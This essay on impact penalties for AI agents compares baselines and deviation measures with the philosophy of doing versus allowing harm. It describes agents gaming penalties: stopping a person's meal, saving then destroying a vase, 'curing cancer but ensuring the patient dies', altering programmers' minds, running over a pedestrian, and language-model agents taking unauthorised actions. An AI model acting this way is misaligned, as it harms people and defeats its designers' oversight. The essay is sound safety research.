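# Doing and Allowing Harm in Impact Penalties for AI Agents

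## Impact penalties, baselines, and doing versus allowing harm

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. Researchers proposed it to guard against side effects, which are changes the agent makes that its designer did not ask for. Every impact penalty measures change against a baseline, a description of how the world would otherwise have been. The choice of baseline determines which harms count as the agent's doing and which it may allow without penalty. Moral philosophers have debated much the same distinction, between doing and allowing harm, since the 1960s.

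### Why a task reward is not enough

Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If knocking the vase over is quicker, the robot will probably do so. A reward that covers only one aspect of the world implicitly gives every other aspect a value of zero, so even a tiny gain on the task outweighs breaking the vase.

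The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has sockets to short out and walls to damage. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) considered it laborious and brittle to write out every such constraint by hand. A general penalty for change looks attractive because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so, as Amodei and colleagues argued, a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better.

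Agents built on language models have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests eleven such models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent changed or sent something the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where any action before a clarifying question counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, the figure for successful runs was 4.1%. The test counted unauthorised acts whether or not they hurt anyone. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for the worse cases, in which a coding agent finishes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way.

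Impact penalties are meant for harms that nobody thought to list. Where a designer can list the bad acts in advance, a simple penalty on those acts works well. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small language model on a benchmark of shell commands. When rewarded only for the outcome, the model committed 3.71 violations per episode. With an added penalty for destructive commands that a program could recognise, it committed 0.66, at about the same low rate of success.

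### The penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each time step as

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁ ; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the resulting state, and *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same time step. The deviation measure *d* gives the size of the difference between these two states, and β sets the weight of that difference relative to the task reward.

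Suppose an agent crossing a small room earns 50 for reaching the far side and loses 1 for every move. The straight path takes four moves and goes through a vase, while the detour takes six. Without a penalty, the straight path is worth 46 and the detour 44, so the agent breaks the vase. Now let *d* be 1 if the vase is broken at the end and 0 if it is whole, and subtract β*d* from the agent's total. With β at 10, the straight path is worth only 36, so the agent takes the detour. Any β above 2 has this effect.

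If furniture blocks the way round, the agent can only break the vase, which scores 46 − β, or stand still, which scores 0. It breaks the vase whenever β is below 46. With a β between 2 and 46, the agent therefore spares the vase when doing so lowers its score only slightly, and breaks it when the task requires it.

In a real setting, nobody knows these numbers beforehand. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) considered starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it gradually. They warned that a single step could skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous, and that for some tasks no useful range exists.

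### Three baselines

Two of the three common baselines rely on a null action, often called a no-op, that represents doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. This is a strange definition of doing nothing for an agent controlling a moving vehicle, and rival definitions exist. To see how the baselines differ, suppose a cat in the room will push the vase off its table after three minutes unless something stops it.

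- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In this baseline the vase stays whole for good.
- The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent taken the null action at every step from the start. The vase is whole for three minutes and broken afterwards.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent taken the null action instead of its latest action, with all its earlier actions left in place. The designer's program works it out afresh at every step.

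The two inaction baselines also differ in how long a penalty lasts. If there is no cat and the agent breaks the vase itself, the initial inaction baseline gives it a penalty at every later step, because the vase would still be whole if the agent had done nothing from the start. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty only once, because the broken vase is part of the baseline by the next step. If the harm is delayed, as when the agent nudges a vase that falls some seconds later, the stepwise comparison also needs an inaction rollout, which is a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from then on.

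Amodei and colleagues pointed out early on that the starting state is a poor baseline, because an agent penalized for any distance from it will resist every source of change, including natural processes and other people's actions. They suggested comparing with a passive policy instead, to isolate the changes caused by the agent's intervention. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), likewise uses the baseline to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the typical baseline in this literature as a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

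### Loss-only and absolute measures

After fixing the baseline, the designer must choose *d*. Krakovna and colleagues study measures that assign a value *V* to a state and compare the actual state with the baseline. In relative reachability, *V* is how easily the agent could still reach each possible state of the world from that state. In attainable utility, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed, *V* is how well the agent could still do at each of a range of other goals. Both measures average the differences over all the states or goals.

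A loss-only measure counts a difference only when the actual state is worse than the baseline: max(*V*(baseline) − *V*(actual), 0). An absolute measure counts a difference in either direction: |*V*(baseline) − *V*(actual)|. The original relative reachability is loss-only and the original attainable utility is absolute, but either rule can be combined with either kind of value.

The cat brings out the difference. Suppose the agent shoos it away and the vase survives. Measured against inaction, the world now has one more vase in it than it would have had. A loss-only measure adds no charge for this, whereas an absolute measure charges for the rescue as if it were damage. Counting only the vase, the possibilities are these:

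| Event | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the vase (no cat) | Charge at every later step | Charge at every later step | One charge |
| The cat breaks the vase while the agent stands by | Charge at every later step | Free | Free |
| The agent stops the cat | Free | Loss-only: free. Absolute: charge at every later step | Loss-only: free. Absolute: one charge |

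Under the starting-state baseline, the agent has as much reason to stop the cat from breaking the vase as to avoid breaking it itself. Krakovna and colleagues observed this kind of interference in experiments with conveyor belts. They also found that under the initial inaction baseline, the agent undid a rescue after completing it.

### Doing harm and allowing harm

An agent that stands by while the cat breaks the vase has allowed a harm without doing one. The same distinction applies to people. Suppose one man pushes a swimmer's head under water and the swimmer dies. Another man has a rope within reach but does not throw it to a drowning stranger, who also dies. Each man could have acted so that the victim lived. Most people think pushing the swimmer under is much harder to justify than failing to throw the rope, though whether they are right has long been disputed.

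Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate, starts from the chain of events that ends in the harm. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out her view, an agent can stand in four relations to such a harmful sequence:

- Initiating it means setting it going, as by pushing a man into a river.
- Sustaining it means keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. The man has nearly reached the bank, and someone shoves him back into the current.
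- Enabling it means removing a barrier that would have stopped it. A rope across the river would have caught him, and someone unties it.
- Forbearing to prevent it means failing to take a step that would have stopped it, such as throwing him a line.

Foot counts initiating and sustaining harm as doing it, and enabling and forbearing to prevent harm as allowing it. This differs from the distinction between acting and not acting. She classes untying a rope as allowing, even though it takes an act. An actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled.

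Fiona Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* finds this account the most promising, but incomplete. On Woollard's reading of Foot, to allow a harm is to stand aside from a sequence that is "appropriately independent" of one's behaviour. That cannot mean causally independent, because the bystander with the rope usually could have changed the outcome, and Foot does not say what else it means.

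### The counterfactual tests

Foot's account would be hard for a designer to program, because a simulator produces states of the world and does not mark out "the sequence" that led to a harm. Comparing two states is easier, and some philosophers have also tried to distinguish doing harm from allowing it by comparison. They imagine the situation without some feature of the agent. On their view, the agent did the harm if it would not have occurred in that imagined situation, and merely allowed it otherwise.

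Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction, examined a simple version that imagines the agent never existed. A narrower version supposes only that the agent was not present. Alan Donagan's 1977 version supposes that the agent abstained from intervening in the course of nature at the relevant moment, perhaps as if asleep or in a trance. All three give the right answer about the drownings, because the swimmer would have lived without the man who pushed, while the stranger would have drowned even without the man who kept his rope.

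These tests closely resemble the baselines. Imagining that the agent never existed, or was not there, removes all of its conduct, and the initial inaction baseline does the same by replacing every action since the start with the null action. Donagan's test removes the agent's agency at one moment but keeps its earlier actions, as the stepwise inaction baseline does. The order of events then matters. Suppose a man pushes a swimmer under and a moment later stands back while the swimmer sinks. A test applied only to the second moment classes the standing back as allowing, because by then the swimmer would have drowned even if the man had fallen asleep.

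All of these comparisons depend on taking inaction as the alternative. Kagan also considered asking only whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had reacted differently. He pointed out that the distinction between doing and allowing harm then disappears, because the stranger would have lived if the bystander had not refused to help. The matching baseline for an AI agent would contain the results of some more helpful action, so the penalty would apply to every rescue the agent had passed up.

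### The king and the machine that never came on

Kagan's best-known objection to the existence test involves two princes. The younger squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The king refuses, and the younger brother starves. The king has clearly allowed a death but has not killed anyone. But if the king had never existed, the younger prince would have inherited the crown and had plenty to eat, so the existence test counts the refusal as doing harm. The test goes wrong because removing the king also vacates his position, which someone else then fills. As Woollard notes, a test that removes only the king's power to act gets the answer right, because an unconscious king would not have fed anyone either.

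Armstrong and Levinstein chose a baseline of this more drastic kind. In their set-up, the AI starts only if a signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, so there is a tiny chance that the AI never comes on. The penalty compares the world given that the signal arrived with the world given that it did not. One of their suggested measures describes each world by a vast number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizes the largest change that the AI's activation makes to the probability of any of them.

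Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that "never deployed" is slightly different from the inaction baseline that later work adopted, in which the agent is present but idle. An agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. If people trip over a robot parked in a doorway, the inaction baseline includes their falls, so the robot is not penalized for them, even though they would not have happened without the robot.

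People would also react to the AI's absence. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if their AI failed to start, its designers would probably just try to turn it on again. Armstrong's blog post *humans get different counterfactuals* adds that people who had just seen such an improbable failure might decide that all their models were wrong and behave wildly.

Suppose a company replaces its night watchman with a robot, and the robot rolls past a small fire that the watchman would have put out. If the baseline is a world in which the company never installed the robot, the robot is penalized for the burnt building. If the baseline is a robot that stood idle all night, there is no penalty for the fire, because the building burns in that world too. The "never deployed" baseline therefore counts a failure to help as doing harm, as the existence test did with the king's refusal. A designer may want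 that result for a watchman's replacement, but it depends on whom the robot displaced and not on anything the robot did.

### What the baseline already contains

The agent is not penalized for anything the baseline already contains. Under the starting-state baseline, this exempts only the conditions the agent found on arrival. Under either inaction baseline, it exempts every harm that would have happened without the agent's help. In the comments on her post, Krakovna defends the exemption by arguing that if someone dies while the agent is not deployed, the death is neither the agent's responsibility nor part of its impact. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought this kind of inference was confused. Unlike an absent agent, which had nothing to do with the death, an agent that stood by could have prevented it.

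Some designers draw the same distinction for practical reasons. Li and Shi's rule for training language-model agents is to penalise "*commission*, never omission". If a designer penalises an agent for unproductive steps, the agent can avoid the penalty most easily by taking no steps.

Leike and colleagues identified the weak point of the inaction baseline, which is that doing nothing may itself lead to a bad outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein give the extreme example of an asteroid on course for Earth. The baseline, a world in which the AI was never switched on, includes the strike, so a single low-impact AI assigned to aim a laser at the asteroid would not do so. To get around this, they divide the work between two AIs. Each supplies one coordinate and considers only the worlds in which the other is switched off, where the laser misses and little changes. Without such an arrangement, the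 agent incurs no penalty for letting the asteroid hit, whatever the value of β, because β multiplies a deviation of zero. Under an absolute measure like Armstrong and Levinstein's, raising β only increases the penalty for the rescue.

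## Sushi and a vase on conveyor belts: preventing events and undoing a rescue

An agent may carry out a rescue in spite of the penalty, because the task reward is larger. Afterwards it can still reduce the penalty by undoing the rescue. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford University that May, raised this possibility two years before researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described it in a simulated room. He considered a penalty that takes every variable *x*ᵢ in the AI's model of the world and adds up the distances between its value after an action *a* and its value after the null action ∅:

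Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ(*a*) − *x*ᵢ(∅)‖

This is an absolute measure with an inaction baseline. In the baseline the cancer patient dies, so an AI that cures the patient moves the world away from the baseline. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky drew the conclusion: "If you're going to cure cancer, make sure the patient still dies!" An AI that did this would be doing more than letting the patient die, because once the cancer is gone, the patient will live unless something else kills them. The penalty gives the AI a reason to ensure that the patient dies of another cause.

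The victim could also be a stranger. In the online encyclopedia entry *Low impact*, on Arbital, the AI tracks the world's death rate as a single quantity and can hold it steady by killing as many other people as it has cured. Taylor, Yudkowsky and two others (2016) gave a milder example, in which a system builds a house for its operator. Living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy for years. These effects all count as impact, so the system might do better by building the house and then keeping the operator out.

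### The gridworld study

DeepMind researchers tested such incentives in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares, in a study that went through two versions. In the first, *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared the starting-state baseline with the initial inaction baseline and preferred the latter. They already had the example of an agent that saves a vase and then lets it break, but they attributed this behaviour to the deviation measure. An absolute measure penalises the agent for preventing the breakage, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. In their experiments, relative reachability was the only penalty that produced the right behaviour in every room.

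Krakovna and colleagues presented a revised version at a workshop in 2019, with "stepwise" added to the title. They had tested many more combinations of baseline and measure, and the vase problem had reappeared under relative reachability itself.

The agents in the revised study learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the total reward that will follow each action in each state. The program updates the table after every move. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by acting at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and always chose the action with the highest estimate in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

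They scored each agent with a hidden performance function that represented what the designer really wanted, rescaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour. For every combination, they tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. The failures are therefore stronger evidence than the successes, because a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights led to good behaviour, while a score near 1 depends on a search guided by the designer's true preferences. A designer who could write those preferences down would not need an impact penalty. The researchers also gave the agents a perfect model of the null action's effects.

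### Relative reachability

The measure at the centre of the study compares what the agent can still bring about with what it could have brought about from the baseline:

*d*(*s*ₜ ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) · Σₛ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ ; *s*), 0)

Here *s*ₜ is the actual state, *s*′ₜ is the baseline state, *S* is the set of all possible states, and |*S*| is the number of those states. *R*(*x* ; *y*) is the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. For each state the room could be in, the program calculates how much harder that state is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline state, counting zero if it is no harder. It then averages these values.

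Reachability can be undiscounted or discounted. In a world without chance, undiscounted reachability is 1 if the agent can get to the state and 0 if it cannot. Discounted reachability is γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is slightly below 1. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97. With undiscounted reachability, the agent gets a penalty only for making states permanently unreachable, while with discounted reachability it also gets one for making them take longer to reach.

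Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the formula with two vases, which give four possible states: both whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. At the start the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach the states where both are whole or only the right one is broken, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. If it then breaks the right vase, it has lost three states and the penalty rises to 3/4.

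The study included a cruder measure called unreachability, 1 − *R*(*s*ₜ ; *s*′ₜ), which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Without discounting, it is 1 after the first vase breaks and still 1 after the second, so the agent has no reason to spare the second vase. The same weakness appeared in a test room with a box in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner permanently, while a slightly longer one leaves it somewhere the agent can still move it. On either route, the agent finishes on the far side of the box and cannot restore the original layout. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline because it penalized both routes equally. Relative reachability and attainable utility, which is based on the agent's prospects on other goals, did nearly as well as possible.

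### Sushi

In the Sushi room, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Moving does not reduce the reward. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone.

With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because the agent took the dish off the belt before the person could eat it. To see why it did so, suppose, as a simplification, that the dish can be on any of three belt squares, on any of six floor squares, or inside the person. All ten states are reachable at the start. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nine of the ten are out of reach and the penalty is 0.9. If the agent moves the dish to the floor, where it can slide it freely but cannot put it back on the belt, only the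 three belt squares and the meal are out of reach, and the penalty is 0.4. Since moving is free in this room, the agent gives up very little by removing the dish, so even a small β can make it do so.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna pointed out that this penalty is the same whether the person eats the sushi or the agent destroys it. The starting state contains no information about what caused later changes, so the agent is penalized for all of them.

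The starting-state baseline also penalizes the agent for changes that harm nobody. A philosopher who saw no moral difference between doing and allowing harm would expect the agent to save a drowning stranger, but not to take away someone's lunch. In his talk, Yudkowsky recalls a similar complaint about the First Law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, to let them come to harm. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig objected in their AI textbook that nobody wants a robot to stop people crossing the street because there might be an accident. The starting-state baseline is worse in this respect, because it has the agent prevent changes even when there is no risk of harm.

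The unreachability penalty did not make the agent take the sushi, though Krakovna had expected it to. The dish moves along the belt from the first step, and the agent cannot return it to the beginning with everything else in its original place. The starting state is therefore unreachable whatever the agent does, and the penalty stays at its maximum of 1. A constant penalty at every step only gives the agent a reason to reach the goal quickly. According to *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, the measure avoids the bad behaviour "arguably, for the wrong reason". Krakovna called the result an artifact of the gridworld.

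With either inaction baseline, every measure scored nearly perfectly. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the sushi, so the baseline already includes the empty dish.

### A definition of interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) returned to the incentive to interfere, which was behind the Sushi result, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. For some time Krakovna had been able to explain interference only by example, but on AXRP she gave a definition that can be used as a test. The designer picks a baseline policy, such as always taking the null action, and removes the task reward. If the agent then can't do better than following the baseline policy, the penalty gives it no incentive to interfere.

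The starting-state baseline fails because an agent with no task would still fetch the sushi. Both inaction baselines pass in a deterministic world, because an agent that always takes the null action never departs from the baseline and so receives a penalty of zero, the lowest possible.

Suppose a person comes in and eats the sushi in only one run out of ten. If the baseline is an average over all the runs, it contains nine-tenths of a dish. When the person does come, letting them eat leaves less sushi than the baseline, so the agent is penalized and again has a reason to stop the meal. Krakovna wanted to compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulation can do this by replaying the same random numbers with the agent idle, but she did not know how this would carry over to the real world.

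### The vase

The Vase room also has a conveyor belt, but here the agent's task is to stop the event. A vase travels along the belt and will break if it falls off the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and moving doesn't reduce the reward. Without an impact penalty, the agent scored 0.98.

All the measures did well with the starting-state baseline, because the vase is whole in the starting state. This baseline led the agent to deprive the diner of a meal in the sushi environment, but it is harmless when the designer wants the event prevented. With the initial inaction baseline, the discounted forms of relative reachability and unreachability scored 0, because the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward of 50, and then put the vase back to be broken.

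A simple sum shows what the agent gains. Suppose the vase would have broken at step 4, and the agent pays β at every step at which the vase's condition differs from the baseline. If the agent saves the vase and keeps it, the vase is whole from step 4 to step 20 when it should be broken, which makes 17 charges. If the agent puts it back so that it breaks at step 6, the vase differs from the baseline only at steps 4 and 5. For the stepwise baseline, suppose instead that the agent pays β once for each action that changes what will become of the vase. The totals with β = 1 are:

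| What the agent does | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the vase and keeps it | 50 − 17β = 33 | 50 − β = 49 |
| Saves the vase and puts it back | 50 − 2β = 48 | 50 − 2β = 48 |
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |

Under the initial inaction baseline, changing β does not help. At any β above zero, keeping the vase scores lower than saving it and putting it back on the belt. Once β passes about 2.9, keeping the vase also scores lower than never touching it, but until β reaches 25, saving it and putting it back still scores higher than never touching it. Between those two values, the agent will rescue the vase only if it can destroy it afterwards.

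### Why a loss-only measure may not help

The sum above uses an absolute measure, but the discounted form of relative reachability, which counts only losses, has the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues believed in 2018 that a loss-only measure would solve it, because a saved vase is a gain. However, the discounted form also registers a small loss. In the baseline the vase is already broken. When the vase is whole, the agent needs a few steps to break it, so states with a broken vase are slightly harder to reach than in the baseline. If breaking it takes three steps, their reachability is about 0.97 instead of 1. In effect, the agent is penalized for being less able to have a broken vase. The penalty is tiny, but the agent has already collected its reward and loses nothing by moving, so it gains by breaking the vase to remove the penalty.

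Undiscounted reachability ignores the delay. The agent can still reach every state with a broken vase, so under a loss-only measure there is no loss to penalize and nothing to offset. Agents with this penalty kept the vase whole. Agents with the undiscounted absolute version did not, because that version also penalizes gains, and the agent can now reach states with a whole vase that it could not have reached from the baseline. With the loss-only form of discounted attainable utility, agents kept the vase whole some of the time, which the researchers attributed to learning that had not converged.

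The success of the undiscounted loss-only measure is limited, because its penalty gives the agent no reason to protect the vase. Under the initial inaction baseline, a broken vase is not a loss either, since it matches the baseline. The agent therefore ends with 50 whether it keeps the vase or puts it back, so it has no reason to destroy it. An agent without any impact penalty is in the same position, and it also nearly always left the vase whole.

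The full results for the two rooms were as follows:

| Room and measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: relative reachability, attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Sushi: unreachability | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Vase: discounted relative reachability or unreachability | Keeps the vase | Puts it back | Keeps the vase |
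| Vase: undiscounted unreachability, undiscounted loss-only relative reachability | Keeps the vase | Keeps the vase | Keeps the vase |
| Vase: undiscounted absolute relative reachability, absolute attainable utility | Keeps the vase | Puts it back | Keeps the vase |
| Vase: loss-only attainable utility | Keeps the vase | Mixed | Keeps the vase |

### The stepwise baseline

Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise inaction baseline because it did well in both rooms. Once the vase is off the belt, the program computes the baseline from that state, and in that baseline the vase stays whole. The agent gets one penalty for the rescue, since the vase would otherwise have broken, and would get another for putting the vase back, since it would otherwise have survived. Keeping the vase off the belt now scores 49, and putting it back scores 48. A loss-only measure penalizes only putting the vase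 back, so the totals are 50 and 49. The penalties for the rescue and for putting the vase back both depend on an inaction rollout, because the vase breaks only some steps after the action.

Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline were among the best combinations across all the rooms. Undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline performed equally well, but it penalizes only changes that the agent can never reverse. The researchers concluded that a designer who also wants to discourage reversible changes has to use the stepwise baseline. The team that developed attainable utility ran a similar comparison with its own code and got similar results, according to the Alignment Forum summary.

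The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting only when the agent offsets by a separate, later action. Suppose Yudkowsky's AI gives the patient a drug that removes the tumour and then stops the heart on the day the tumour would have been fatal. The program compares the outcome of this one action with that of doing nothing, and the patient dies on the same day in both. Under an absolute measure, the drug therefore receives a smaller penalty than a cure that leaves the patient alive.

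An agent that commits to a whole plan at once has the same opportunity. Naiff and Goel (2023) note in their review of this research, *Low-impact agency*, that comparing a multi-step plan with the same number of steps of inaction amounts to using an initial inaction baseline for those steps. In the Vase room, an agent that chose all 20 steps in advance would again face totals of 33 and 48.

Krakovna later stopped preferring the stepwise baseline because it also discourages an agent from cleaning up after its earlier actions.

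### Interference and offsetting

Interference and offsetting are easy to confuse because in both the agent pulls the world back towards the baseline. Naiff and Goel associate interference with the starting-state baseline and offsetting with the initial inaction baseline. The two differ in who caused the change the agent works against. The person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had never existed, so taking the dish away is interference. The vase is off the belt only because the agent took it off, so putting it back is offsetting.

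Some cases of offsetting look like interference with other people. The system that locks its operator out of the new house is blocking another person's movements, just as the agent in the Sushi room does. But without the system there would have been no house to enter, so this is offsetting. The Arbital entry has a more sinister example, in which an AI alters its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done had it taken the null action. This is also offsetting, because the AI is suppressing people's reactions to its own work.

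Krakovna's test for interference also separates them. The initial inaction baseline passes the test because an agent with no task does best by doing nothing, but the same baseline leads to offsetting once the agent has a task. The agent can only undo an effect it has already had. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the agent causes such an effect when the reward for an action outweighs the penalty, or when it acts at a time when it has no such penalty. The baseline then rewards the agent for reversing what it did, even if the reversal causes harm.

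### Paying for the rescue

By 2021 Krakovna attributed much of the Vase result to the reward function. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and nothing for the vase staying whole. In an early version of the room, the agent collected the reward repeatedly by putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again. Krakovna stopped this by arranging the room so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back.

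She suggested giving the agent a reward *w* for every step in which the vase is whole. In the example above, keeping the vase then gives a total of 20*w* − 17β, putting it back gives 5*w* − 2β, and leaving it on the belt gives 3*w*. Keeping the vase is best whenever *w* is greater than β. On this view, the reward function should specify what the task is meant to achieve, and the penalty should cover only what the agent ought to avoid while achieving it.

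Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, doubted that this would work for more ambitious tasks. People want a cure for cancer because of everything the cured patients will go on to do, and a designer could hardly list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that it would be difficult. She mentioned resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task, so that the new baseline includes the cured patient, but thought this "a bit hacky" and had no settled answer. Filan's objection is especially serious for impact penalties because they are meant to spare the designer from listing everything of value that the agent might destroy, but the initial inaction baseline requires the designer to list everything it might save.

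### Destroying what one has saved

Suppose a robot earns its reward by pulling a drowning man out of a river, and then pushes him back under. He would have drowned if the robot had done nothing from the start, so the initial inaction baseline already includes his death and the robot receives no penalty for it. For the same reason, the philosophical test based on what would have happened in the agent's absence classifies the robot as having merely allowed his death.

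Nobody would accept this excuse from a human rescuer. On Foot's account, the robot has done harm because it started a new sequence of events that ends in a death. Donagan's test gives the same result if we apply it at the moment of the push, because by then the man was safe on the bank and would have lived if the robot had abstained. The stepwise baseline penalizes the push for the same reason. This rescue was complete, but it is harder to say what a rescuer may do with help that is still under way.

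A designer who uses the initial inaction baseline must therefore treat destroying anything the agent has saved as harmless. Destroying it adds no penalty under a loss-only, undiscounted measure, and lowers the penalty under an absolute measure. This exemption does not expire. If an AI cures a woman of a fatal illness, she is still dead in the baseline thirty years later. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people have made decisions that depend on it. The woman may by then have a family and a business with employees, none of which exist in the baseline.

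## An open door and a red light: harm the agent has itself set in motion

An agent can do harm by undoing its own work, as when it puts a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or by failing to undo it. A robot that leaves a door open, or a car that has picked up speed, has started something that may hurt someone unless the agent acts again. In 2020 Krakovna used two such cases to argue against the stepwise inaction baseline, which she and her colleagues had adopted a year earlier. In both, the harm comes some time after the action that causes it.

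### Delayed effects

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is still whole, in mid-air. The simplest form of the stepwise baseline compares this with a whole vase in the agent's hand, and the difference is slight. From then on the agent does nothing, which is also what it does in the baseline, so the vase falls and breaks in both cases, and the agent receives almost no penalty for breaking it.

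Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in 1947. In his story *Little Lost Robot*, some robots have a modified First Law, which forbids them to injure people but not to let people come to harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin warns a colleague that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man without breaking the law, if it knew it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot would be, in Calvin's words, "no longer the active medium". It could then change its mind and let the weight hit him, because the modified law does not forbid inaction.

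Inaction rollouts close this loophole. When the agent lets go of the vase, the program runs two forecasts in which the agent does nothing further, one starting with the vase in the air and the other with the vase still in the agent's hand. The vase breaks only in the first forecast, so the agent is penalized for the breakage as soon as it lets go. Asimov's robot would likewise be penalized for the crushed man as soon as it released the weight, whatever it intended to do next.

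These forecasts are limited because they leave out everything the agent will do later. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps but cannot prepare for its landing in the rollout, so it may be penalized for a fall that would never have happened. They recommend developing forecasts in which the agent follows some other policy, such as its current one.

That change would bring back Asimov's loophole for an agent that decides afresh at every step. When the robot releases the weight, its current policy is to catch it, so the forecast contains no injury and the robot incurs no penalty. At the next step it decides again, and if it does nothing, its conduct matches the stepwise baseline, so it incurs no penalty for the injury either.

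### The open door

In Krakovna's first example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, strangers may come in. Lindner and colleagues discuss a version in which the wind blows through the open door and knocks over a vase.

Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the door stays open in the forecast. Closing the door afterwards does not cancel that penalty. Leaving it open adds no further penalty, because the open door is by then part of the baseline. With an absolute measure, the agent would be penalized again for closing the door, since this saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

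The initial inaction baseline handles this case well. If the agent had stayed at home, the door would have remained shut and the vase intact. By closing the door, the agent returns the house to that state and incurs a smaller penalty.

Closing the door is offsetting, like putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but the designer wants the door closed. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by what the agent reverses. The open door was only a means of getting to the store, whereas the unbroken vase was the reason for taking it off the belt. Krakovna calls effects like the unbroken vase task effects, which are close to what philosophers call intended effects. Neither inaction baseline distinguishes task effects from other effects, so the initial baseline encourages the agent to reverse everything it has done, and the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to reverse anything. Krakovna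 describes this as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding undesirable offsetting.

### The red light

Her other example has higher stakes. An agent drives along a straight road and gets its reward when it reaches the far end. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed by default, so it continues forward if the agent takes the null action. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light along the way. To avoid hitting the pedestrian and still reach the end, the agent has to stop at the light and then accelerate again.

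Suppose the reward is 10, the harm to the pedestrian is 20, and waiting at the light reduces the reward by 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the measure is loss-only and that the penalty counts the harm to the pedestrian only once.

| What the agent does | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Drives through the red light | 10 − 20β | 10 − 20β |
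| Stops, then drives on | 9 − 20β | 9 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a 20β penalty for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, because in the forecast it never brakes. It therefore sets off only if β is below 0.5. Once it is moving, stopping would lower its reward by 1 without reducing that penalty, so it runs the pedestrian over. An absolute measure further discourages stopping by adding another 20β penalty, because stopping changes what would have happened. No value of β makes the agent set off and then stop for the pedestrian.

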